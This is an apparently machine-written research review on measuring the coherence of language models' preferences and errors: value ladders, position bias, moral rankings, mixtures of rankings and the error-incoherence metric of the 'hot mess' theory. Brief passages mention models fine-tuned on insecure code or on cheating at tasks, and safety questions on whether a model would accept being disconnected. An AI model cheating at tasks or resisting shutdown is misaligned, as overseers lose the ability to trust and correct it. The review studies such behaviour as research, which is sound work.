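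To test this, the researchers took outcomes from the dataset of Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. Human reviewers marked 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then judged all 146 ladders. A ladder passed only if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher step at least 95% of the time, put all seven shuffled steps in the right order, and found no serious faults in at least four of the six steps up. One hundred ladders passed.

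Ajayi and colleagues gave these ladders to 16 model configurations, which included some models both with and without reasoning before the answer. In the simpler of their two tests, a model chose between two steps of the same ladder. Scores ranged from 90.8% to 99.4%, excluding a base model (one without further training as an assistant) that did not take this test.

The screening partly explains this ceiling. It removed the ladders that gave a strong model trouble, so it is unsurprising that another strong model scores high on the rest. Screening was reasonable because a contradiction on a badly written ladder would be weak evidence about the model, but it also removed questions that might have separated the strongest models.

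The models' scores differ more when the same answers are scored by ladder, counting only ladders on which a model got every comparison right. Ministral, with 3 billion parameters, got 12 of the 100 ladders entirely right, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning got 85. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, scored 95.8%, 98.4% and 99.0% on single comparisons but got only 24, 56 and 70 ladders entirely right. With reasoning, they got 64, 79 and 85. Larger versions did better on this test, although GPT models may have had an advantage in matching the judgments of another GPT model.

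Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, is in both studies and picked the better step 95.9% of the time, so its inconsistency is less likely to come from failing to understand the outcomes. That explanation remains plausible for the smallest models in the earlier study, which had at most about a tenth as many parameters.

The main test compared every step with the same 30 outside statements. For each pair, Ajayi and colleagues asked ten times in each order, at a temperature of 0, and recorded how often the model chose the step. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. They also applied the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether the individual answers rise with the steps by more than chance would explain. The table gives 12 of the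 16 configurations, without reasoning unless marked:

| Model | Better step chosen | Ladders ordered perfectly | Strict monotonicity | Curves with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 72 | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 74 | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 97.7% | 47 | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 34 | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| Ministral 3B | 90.8% | 12 | 58.2% | 83.6% |
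| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 24 | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 56 | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 70 | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning | 98.5% | 64 | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 79 | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 85 | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GLM-4.5 base | – | – | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Strict monotonicity doesn't increase steadily with size. Within GPT-5.4, Mini beats both Nano, the smallest version, and the largest version, with or without reasoning. The two small models from other companies match the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raises GPT-5.4's scores so much that Nano with reasoning beats the largest version without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from capability. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, may make the small model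 more coherent than the large one.

### Curves that pass by staying flat

Strict monotonicity also has a ceiling because it accepts ties. If a model strongly prefers every step on the ladder to an outside statement, it chooses the ladder step every time. The win rate is then 1 at all seven steps, and the curve passes even though it doesn't show whether the model responds to the steps. A curve that stays at 0 passes for the same reason.

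This seems to partly explain Opus 4.6's scores. With reasoning, it has the highest monotonicity, 80.1%, but the lowest share of curves with a significant rise, 58.0%. At least 22% of its curves must therefore have passed without a significant rise, compared with at least 12.5% when it ran without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues describe Opus's average curves as "notably flat". Opus can tell the steps apart, since it chose the better one about 98% of the time in direct comparisons. The curves are probably flat because many of the outside statements were too far from the ladders in value for the steps to matter.

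The same pattern appears more weakly across all 16 configurations. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between monotonicity and the share of curves that rise significantly is −0.54, or −0.47 without the base model. This is suggestive at best, because there are so few configurations and several are versions of the same model.

To help identify the cause, Ajayi and colleagues predicted held-out choices from the step and the outside statement, then shuffled the step labels to see how much the statement alone could predict. It predicted most for Opus, and across the 16 configurations this measure correlated at −0.87 with the share of rising curves. So the models with few rising curves seem to base their choices mainly on the outside statement. But flat curves can't explain every high score. Nemotron 3 Super without reasoning passed on 71.9% of its curves and had a significant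 rise on 89.6%, the highest share in the study, so most of its passes must come from rising curves.

The test can also fail curves in the middle of the range, where small random variations show up. Ajayi and colleagues give win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 as an example of a curve that passes. Suppose these are a model's true rates and a researcher estimates each from 20 independent answers. Chance would produce a dip in most samples, so the curve would pass only about 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0, the answers vary less than this, which makes ties more common.

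Ties also raise the share of curves that would pass by chance. If a model flipped a coin for each of the 20 answers at each step, about 0.2% of its curves would pass. If it flipped once per step and gave the same answer all 20 times, every win rate would be 0 or 1. Eight of the 128 possible curves never fall, so 6.25% would pass.

This may explain why the GLM-4.5 base model passed on only 10.1% of its curves. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from the probabilities it gave each answer, not from the answers it produced. If the win rates kept the decimals in those probabilities, exact ties would be rare, and even a tiny fall would make a curve fail. The model's other scores fit this explanation, since a curve that never falls can approximate its win rates very closely, and 87.4% of its curves rise significantly. In an appendix, Ajayi and colleagues instead attribute the low score to a strong trend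 in the wrong direction, but that is hard to reconcile with the 87.4%, because the significance test counts only rises.

A fall in the curve is also a much less serious inconsistency than a preference cycle. If a model chooses step 4 over a statement 95% of the time and step 5 over it 90% of the time, the curve fails strict monotonicity. But the model still prefers both steps to the statement, and if it also prefers step 5 to step 4, the three preferences form a ranking. A model could therefore fail strict monotonicity on 40% of its curves and still have a cycle rate below 1%. Ajayi and colleagues define measures that would help, including one that counts only statistically significant falls, but they don't include them in their results tables.

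They reject noise as an explanation for the failures because the failures vary by subject, and they reason that simple noise would affect all subjects equally. Monotonicity was highest for ladders about life and species and lowest for those about personal freedom and religion. But in the random utility model, the same noise reverses more choices where the gaps in utility are narrower, so it can affect some subjects more than others. There were also only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

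Flat curves don't explain why the largest GPT-5.4 model scores lower on monotonicity than Mini. Fewer of its curves rise significantly, so accepting ties should have helped it more, yet its monotonicity is 13 points lower without reasoning and 16 points lower with it. It also orders the ladders better than Mini in direct comparisons. Its lower monotonicity is therefore evidence against a simple rise in coherence with scale, though only from one family of models.

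## When hard choices make models look random, are they?

A model that splits its answers evenly between two options may have no preference between them. It may also be unable to rank them, fail to understand the text, or be answering by position or format. Any of these can lower repeat agreement to about 50%.

Suppose a model picks each of two charities half the time. If it is indifferent, a noticeable improvement to one charity should make the model choose that one. If it can't rank them, because one protects a rare orchid and the other restores a cathedral, it violates completeness, and the improvement may change nothing. If the model doesn't understand what one charity does, a plain description may give it a firm preference. A researcher can also test comprehension separately and could compare models with similar scores. If the model is answering by position, reversing the order of the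 charities will change which one it picks.

Indifference and inability to rank are hard to tell apart in a noisy model, because a small improvement barely changes its choices in either case. One solution is to check first whether the model reliably prefers the improved charity to the original. If it does, but still splits evenly between the improved charity and the other charity, indifference is a poor explanation. The seven-step ladders of Ajayi and colleagues would suit this test. A model that can tell the steps apart but can't rank the two charities would show a win rate near 50% at every step.

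### A model that always answers "A"

Suppose a model answers "A" to every question, and a researcher asks it to choose between charities X and Y twenty times in each order:

| Order of the options | Times it chose X | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| X is A, Y is B | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Y is A, X is B | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| Both orders pooled | 20 of 40 | 50% |

The model's firm preference in each order and its indifference in the pooled answers don't reflect anything about the charities. Its cycle rate is just as arbitrary, because it depends on how the researcher orders the options. The model never produces a cycle if the options in every pair follow the order of one fixed list, but it always produces one if the questions are "X or Y", "Y or Z" and "Z or X".

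Real models can come close to this. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts. The models picked the first text in 11% to 92% of choices, depending on the run, and order decided the outcome for a median of 40% of items. Position also seems to matter more when the choice is hard. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose earlier options more often as the list grew, even though the right answers were spread evenly. They still did so when the researchers reversed the numbering, so they were responding to the options' positions, not their labels.

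Researchers often measure position bias by how often a model changes its verdict when the two options are swapped, but this rate can't identify the cause. *LCES* (2025), a study of essay scoring, reports that the language model Mistral-7B changed its verdict on 51.4% of comparisons in one dataset. Always answering "A" would have changed every verdict, while guessing at random would have changed about half. Mistral could have been guessing, or it could have followed position on about half the pairs and quality on the rest.

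The direction of the changes helps distinguish guessing from a position habit. If a model guesses at random and happens to pick the same position in both orders, that position is equally likely to be first or second. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases and whichever came first both times in only one, which is a position habit. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the order mattered in 142 cases, with 68 choices of the second summary and 38 of the first, which is closer to what guessing would produce.

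### Seven moral principles and two standards

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' moral choices fit a ranking. They used one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each describing a violation of one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. A model saw two descriptions and had to reply with the number of the morally worse one. The researchers asked about all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model.

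The researchers did not need to repeat questions, because they read the probabilities each model assigned to "1" and "2" before it answered. This excluded models whose probabilities aren't available, such as Claude. The researchers also had to switch reasoning off in the others.

A set passed the lenient standard if some ranking of the seven principles agreed with the model at least 50% of the time on every pair. The strict standard raised this to 90%. A separate test allowed the model to draw on several rankings, as long as each was free of cycles. The table shows how many of the 12 sets passed:

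| Model | 50% standard | 90% standard | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek look about equally coherent at 50%, but at 90% GPT-5.2 passes six sets and DeepSeek passes none. At 90%, DeepSeek is therefore tied with Gemini and behind Llama 4.

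The lenient standard has a ceiling because, like Buchanan and Foster's transitivity score, it doesn't measure how firmly a model chooses. With exact probabilities, any chooser that fits the random utility model would pass every set, however large its noise. No model passed all 12 sets, so none reached this ceiling. The 24 failures are informative because noise of this kind can't explain them. Some may still be trivial, since a probability of 49.9% on one pair counts the same as 5%.

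Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices fit a ranking, so even Llama 4's four passes on this test are far more than random leanings would produce.

The strict standard creates a floor because a single close pair fails the whole set. To choose the worse violation 90% of the time, a model needs a gap between the two of about 1.3 times the noise. Ranking seven principles this reliably requires six such gaps, so the top and bottom principles must be at least 7.7 times the noise apart. A model that considers two violations equally wrong cannot pass, because it will split evenly between them. In an earlier study, people rated how wrong each violation was, and in four of the six severity levels at least two of the seven had the same average rating. A model that agreed with those people would fail at those four levels without contradicting itself. The format also left little room to express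 a tie, and Gemini never gave replies such as "Both" or "Neither" a probability above 0.074%.

A model can pass at 90% without judging the violations consistently. Grok passed only once, at the highest severity level with the options in reversed order. It ranked an ambassador's joke about the stupidity of Americans as the worst violation and a man blocking his wife from leaving home as the least bad. In the original order, these two had swapped places. In 20 of the 21 pairs, Grok favoured the same option number in both orders, whichever violation it was attached to. Across all five models, changing the order changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 cases.

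When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed the 50% standard, and all four put harm to physical well-being first and disloyalty last. The researchers consider this an artifact of averaging. They have a point, because averaging can make choices fit a mixture of rankings but can never stop them from fitting one. But averaging over both orders also reduces position bias, and the human raters also judged the physical harm worse than the disloyalty at every severity level. The average therefore probably reflects some real response to content. Wasson and colleagues also say that the averages match none of the individual sets, but in their appendix GPT-5.2's average ranking matches its ranking at the fourth severity level in both orders.

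### Several rankings at once

A model that switches between rankings can look less coherent than one that guesses. Suppose a model has three rankings, XYZ, YZX and ZXY, and picks one at random for each question. It then prefers X to Y two-thirds of the time, and likewise Y to Z and Z to X. If asked the same question twice, it gives the same answer 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. If asked each of the three questions once, it gives answers that form a cycle 33% of the time, against 25% for coin flips, even though none of its rankings contains a cycle.

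Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that something like this explains much of the inconsistency in real models. They tested seven models with public weights on four sets of 50 items. From each pair of items, the models chose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit, a dilemma from the Moral Machine survey. They asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders, and labeled the options with randomly chosen letters.

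Their measure uses strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. A model that chooses by flipping a fair coin meets this condition, because all three rates are 50%. Violations larger than sampling error would produce therefore suggest that a model isn't simply guessing.

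To check this, Chawla and colleagues built a null model, a simulation of what one noisy ranking would produce. They scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a curve that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. The curve could have any shape as long as a larger difference never lowered the probability. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared the violations with the real ones. The table gives the excess of the real violations, as the average shortfall in percentage points. Each figure is the median of eight analyses, each with the wording and order fixed:

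| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 | – |

Every excess in the table is statistically significant, and neither wording nor order can explain it, because both were fixed. The sizes vary a great deal, and the smallest model has the largest excess on every task. Qwen 3.6 has almost no excess on city populations but matches the much smaller Gemma 3 on the moral dilemmas, so how models compare depends on the task.

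These results are good evidence against a single ranking with equal noise on every item, but the null model doesn't cover unequal noise. Suppose a model is clear about how much it values A and B but very unsure about C. If the average values are 2, 0.5 and 0, and the standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 4, it chooses A over B 98% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 69%. That is a 29-point violation, even though the choices come from a single ranking with independent noise. Mazeika and colleagues' model allows for this because it gives each item its own variance.

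This could explain one of Chawla and colleagues' examples. DeepSeek-R1 treated Denver, the 19th-largest US city, sometimes as the third-largest of the 50 in the test and sometimes as the 41st. Sets of three that included Denver violated the condition 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. The model may have several rankings of cities, or one ranking in which Denver's place is very uncertain. GPT-OSS's answers are stronger evidence of several rankings. On the moral dilemmas, it tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Unequal noise around one ranking can't produce a cycle like that, except through sampling error.

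Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five rankings. Each ranking also had a fixed chance of a coin flip, because models sometimes state that they are picking at random or refuse to choose. On pairs left out of the fit, the mixtures usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

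The number of rankings in a mixture is a poor measure of coherence. On the half-life task, both Gemma models and OLMo had one ranking each. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge switch between several rankings of isotopes, while models with none use a single uninformative ranking. If so, a model with no knowledge could look as unified as one with the right answers. OLMo also had the largest excess of violations on this task, so its single ranking leaves much of its inconsistency unexplained.

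Wasson and colleagues' results also count against mixtures as a full explanation, since a mixture fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. Their test is much more demanding than Chawla and colleagues' test, though. It requires a mixture to reproduce all 21 probabilities almost exactly, whereas Chawla and colleagues test whether a mixture predicts better than a single ranking. Mixtures may be a better approximation than one noisy ranking and still be wrong in detail.

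Analyzing each pair separately would miss some structure. If a model used two opposite rankings equally often and chose between them anew for each question, every pair would split 50/50, as if the model were flipping a coin. To detect the rankings, a researcher would have to ask several questions in one conversation and check whether the answers fit a single ranking.

### Sets of three that cannot be tested

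In *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), three language models judged which of two long answers to a question was better. The paper reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Although these rates differed threefold, the judges agreed with human preferences almost equally often (68 to 69%).

The meaning of these rates depends on whether the researchers counted sets that couldn't have produced a cycle. If a judge prefers B to both A and C, or prefers both of them to B, its choice between A and C can't create a cycle, and Jahan and colleagues class the set as not testable. Of the eight possible outcomes for three answers, four are untestable in this sense and two of the other four are cycles. If the researchers dropped the untestable sets, choosing at random would produce cycles 50% of the time, not the usual 25%.

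The paper doesn't report how many sets were testable or whether the untestable ones stayed in the total. If the untestable sets were excluded, and the labels A, B and C were assigned at random, the reported rates correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all sets. Excluding them would also mean that each model was tested on different sets. About a third of sets would be testable for a judge with a perfect ranking, compared with half for a judge that chose at random.

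### When harder problems change the language of the answer

Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, measured a different kind of consistency, whether a model keeps to the language it was told to use. They gave models math problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 98.1% of its answers in Bengali on the easiest Bengali problems, but 0.5% at the next level. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model stayed at or above 90% in all eight languages, even on the hardest problems.

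Someone who tested only the easiest Bengali problems could have concluded that both models were reliable. The smaller model fell to nearly zero because it almost always used a language other than Bengali, which doesn't mean it had become random. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9% although the problems were harder. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% as the share of answers in Swahili fell from 85.3% to 1.6%. Shafique and Marchisio attribute these gains to a shift towards the model's dominant language.

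The difference between the two models may not be due to size. Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, had no sudden drop in any of the eight languages. The large Qwen model kept to the requested language only in its answers. When told to reason in Arabic, it never did, so its reasoning would have scored at the floor even at the lowest difficulty.

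## What happens when coherence is measured as a share of a model's errors?

When questions have right answers, a researcher can check whether a model's mistakes repeat. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time seems to hold a false belief or follow a bad rule, while a model whose wrong answers vary seems merely unreliable. The difference matters to people who worry that a powerful AI might pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, because the AI would probably have to behave consistently to make much progress toward that goal.

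Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", according to which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. The first evidence came from a small survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey measured people's impressions, and its question about coherence combined several ideas, including whether an entity pursues a single fixed goal and whether it undermines itself. These can differ, since a large company may have many goals without undermining any of them.

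*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tests the theory on language models. Sohl-Dickstein is a co-author, and the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Bias and variance in a model's answers

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. A score of 0 is taken to mean that every error repeats, and a score of 1 that every error is inconsistent.

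In statistics, the variation usually comes from retraining a model on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary the worked examples placed before each question and the random draws that produce the answer. On MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they used ten sets of examples and took three answers with each, for 30 answers per question. To check that 30 was enough, they collected 100 per question from OpenAI's o3-mini. The overall estimates settled at about 30 answers, though estimates for single questions did not necessarily.

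Their main evidence on scale comes from Qwen3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters that reason before answering. They divided the questions into equal groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning, so reasoning length is a reasonable proxy for difficulty. It may be a better proxy here than human judgment, since GPQA's own difficulty labels had little relation to how long models reasoned.

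On the easy MMLU groups, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger. On the hardest group it stayed flat or rose, a trend that Hägele and colleagues call noisy. Bias fell with scale at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error. Qwen3 showed the same pattern on GPQA. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On MMLU, the Llama 3 models were an exception, with no rise in error-incoherence on the hardest group.

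Grouping questions this way doesn't equalize the models' error rates. This is a fixed-item comparison: every Qwen3 model got the same questions in each group, and the larger models answered more of them correctly. Accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions, where error-incoherence also tended to rise. Since total error is the denominator of error-incoherence, we need to know how the ratio changes when a model simply gets better.

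### For a pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is the pass rate

The calculation is simplest for SWE-bench, another of the benchmarks in the study. It asks a model to fix problems in real software and checks the result with unit tests, small programs that each pass or fail. Hägele and colleagues count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and measure squared distance from 1. If a model passes a test with probability p, its average result is p, so

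bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

A model that passes half the time has a bias² of 0.25, a variance of 0.25 and an error-incoherence of 0.5. A second model that passes 99% of the time has a bias² of 0.0001, a variance of 0.0099 and an error-incoherence of 0.99. The second model gets the same result on two attempts 98% of the time, compared with 50% for the first, but its error-incoherence is almost twice as high.

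The arithmetic is correct. When a model nearly always succeeds, its only failures are departures from its usual result, and variance measures such departures. But any model with a 99% pass rate on a test would get the same coherence score, whatever caused its failures.

In the earlier worked example, the strong model has noise of 1 and the weak model has noise of 2. Suppose the option they value more is also the correct answer. At a preference gap of 1.5, the strong model picks it 93.3% of the time and the weak model 77.3%. The strong model has higher repeat agreement (87.5% against 64.9%) but also higher error-incoherence (0.93 against 0.77). Halving the noise therefore makes a model look more coherent when measured by repeat agreement and less coherent when measured by error-incoherence.

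Over many tests, error-incoherence is the average pass rate weighted by error:

error-incoherence = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ).

If a model passes one test 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, its error rates are 0.1 and 0.8, and its error-incoherence is (0.09 + 0.16)/0.9, or about 0.28. This is lower than its average pass rate of 55% because error-incoherence weights each test's pass rate by its error rate, so the test the model usually fails counts eight times as much as the other.

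A similar formula holds for multiple-choice questions when each answer is a single letter and the error is squared. On one question,

error-incoherence = (1 − repeat agreement) / (2 × error rate).

As a model improves, its answers usually disagree with each other less and contain fewer errors, so the top and bottom of this fraction both shrink. Error-incoherence rises if the error rate shrinks by a larger proportion than the disagreement, and falls if it shrinks by a smaller one.

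These formulas don't cover answers given as probabilities. Hägele and colleagues also studied three of the leading models of mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. For the main multiple-choice results, they asked these models to state how likely each option was to be correct. A model that assigned 70% to the right option every time would have some error but no variance, so its error-incoherence would be 0.

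### A second analysis of the same answers

In an appendix to *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) examined the metric using the released code and the original answers. Their analysis covers the runs behind the results on scale, in which Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models answered with a single letter. It doesn't cover the runs in which the three commercial models stated probabilities, although Hägele and colleagues report that those models gave similar results in the single-letter format.

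On multiple-choice questions, the main version of error-incoherence uses log-loss instead of squared error. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that an answer gives to the correct option. A wrong letter gives the correct option a probability of zero, which would make the log-loss infinite, so the code replaces zero with about 10⁻¹². Each wrong answer then has a log-loss of about 27.6.

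The average answer in this version is a geometric mean, which exaggerates small leads. With 30 answers, each extra vote one option has over another multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.5, so a five-vote lead becomes odds of about 100 to 1. The average answer is therefore almost the same as the model's most common answer. If that answer is correct, bias is close to zero and error-incoherence is close to 1, however rarely the model makes a mistake. If it is wrong, error-incoherence is roughly the share of answers that differ from the most common one, divided by the share that are wrong.

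Applying both versions to a question with two options gives this table:

| Correct answers | Repeat agreement | Error-incoherence, squared error | Error-incoherence, log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows have the same repeat agreement but nearly opposite error-incoherence scores. Graham and colleagues show the same effect with invented votes on a three-option question. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1.000, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. A model that divides its nine answers evenly among the three options scores 0.940, so it counts as less incoherent than the first model.

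For a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one divided by the number of wrong answers. A question on which a small model always gives the same wrong answer adds to the denominator but not the numerator, so the score rises when a larger model solves that question. Graham and colleagues conclude that the score approaches 1 as accuracy improves, even if answers change less often, and that this alone could produce the reported trend.

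They then calculated four other measures from the same answers. One was entropy, a standard measure of how widely answers are spread over the options. The others were how often two answers to a question differ, how often an answer differs from the model's most common one, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. In all three families, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest on the hardest fifth of MMLU, the full GPQA set, and the hardest fifth of GPQA.

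This is good evidence that the largest models gave more repeatable answers to these questions than the smallest, but it doesn't separate coherence from accuracy. A model that has learned the right answer to a question will tend to repeat it, while one that guesses at random among four options gives the same answer twice only about 25% of the time. Three of the four alternative measures don't use the answer key, but they still depend on how hard the questions are for each model. The same improvement in accuracy may cause both the fall in these measures and the rise in error-incoherence.

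Graham and colleagues' own coherence test doesn't depend on an error rate. They asked 175 questions that a sensible person would find clear and important, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They collected 20 answers to each and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into incompatible positions. Sixteen ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged 1.06 effective positions per question, a figure calculated from entropy. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4.

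The test detects badly inconsistent models well, as intended, but is less suited to comparing model sizes because the ordinary models' scores cluster near the ceiling. The contrast between the ordinary and modified models also partly reflects ability. The two most incoherent modified models, trained on insecure code and on ways of cheating at tasks, scored 16 and 20 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1 on a set of school math problems. Other modified models were incoherent without any such loss, so ability can't be the whole explanation.

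### Wrong answer keys near the ceiling

Error-incoherence can reach 1 only if stronger models eventually solve the questions that weaker models always get wrong, and a wrong answer key prevents this. If the key gives B for a question whose correct answer is A, a capable model will answer A every time and be marked wrong every time. The general form of the decomposition has a third term for random noise in the data, but Hägele and colleagues assume that no answers are mislabelled and set this term to zero, so the whole error on such a question counts as bias.

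An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and that the key is wrong for three questions in each group. A weak and a strong model always miss these three. On the other 97, each model has the same chance of being right on every question in a group, and the pass-or-fail formula applies:

| Group | Model | Correct on the other 97 | Average number of errors | Error-incoherence |
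|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weak | 90% | 12.7 | 0.69 |
| Easy | Strong | 99% | 4.0 | 0.24 |
| Hard | Weak | 30% | 70.9 | 0.29 |
| Hard | Strong | 60% | 41.8 | 0.56 |

The strong model makes fewer errors than the weak model on both easy and hard questions, but its error-incoherence is lower on the easy ones and higher on the hard ones. Wrong keys account for about three-quarters of its remaining errors on the easy questions but only 7% on the hard ones, where the main difference is that it sometimes succeeds on questions the weak model usually fails.

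The Qwen3 models show the same two trends on MMLU. The idea that wrong answer keys contribute to the fall on easy questions is inferred from the formula, and neither Hägele and colleagues nor Graham and colleagues tested it. A researcher could test it by checking the keys of the questions that the largest models always miss, removing the questions with faulty keys and recalculating error-incoherence. Shared misconceptions could have the same effect, since any question that a strong model always misses will lower its error-incoherence.

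The weak model in the example has higher error-incoherence on the easy group than on the hard one, but Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence on GPQA rose with reasoning length for every size of Qwen3. A few wrong keys and a uniform rise in accuracy therefore don't explain all of their results.

### Longer reasoning at similar accuracy

Hägele and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that errors are more inconsistent when models reason for longer. They found this on multiple-choice questions, on SWE-bench and on safety-related questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. It held for the three commercial models as well as Qwen3.

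The pass-rate effect is a less convincing explanation here. Models are less accurate on questions that they reason about for longer, so this effect by itself would lower error-incoherence on those questions, but the researchers found the opposite. On GPQA, the different sizes of Qwen3 also had nearly identical error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger models were more accurate. The distribution of errors across questions could still matter, because if the few errors on easy questions come mainly from questions that a model always misses, error-incoherence will be low there even if the model reasons the same way as it does on harder questions.

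To separate reasoning length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared a model's answers to the same question. They split the answers at the median length and calculated error-incoherence for each half. On SWE-bench, they split the attempts by number of actions instead. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half.

This part of the study comes closest to holding the error rate constant, although it compares two sets of answers from one model instead of comparing two models. The error rates are also matched imperfectly. A SWE-bench score counts a task as solved only if every unit test passes, while error-incoherence depends on the individual tests, so sets of answers with equal scores can have different error rates on those tests. On GPQA, sets with the same average accuracy can differ in accuracy on individual questions.

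One objection is that the result may reflect the questions more than the models. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a longer one could lead to any of them. Almost any reasoner would then give more varied answers on longer attempts. If so, the correlation still holds and may be enough to predict which failures will be erratic, but it is weaker evidence that longer reasoning makes a model's errors less consistent.

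Many commercial models have a setting, the reasoning budget, that controls how much they reason. In the study, increasing this budget on GPQA improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself were the main cause of inconsistent errors, a larger budget should have made them more common. It seems more likely that when a model is uncertain of an answer, it reasons for longer and its answers vary more.

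Hägele and colleagues also reduced error-incoherence by averaging. They collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same.

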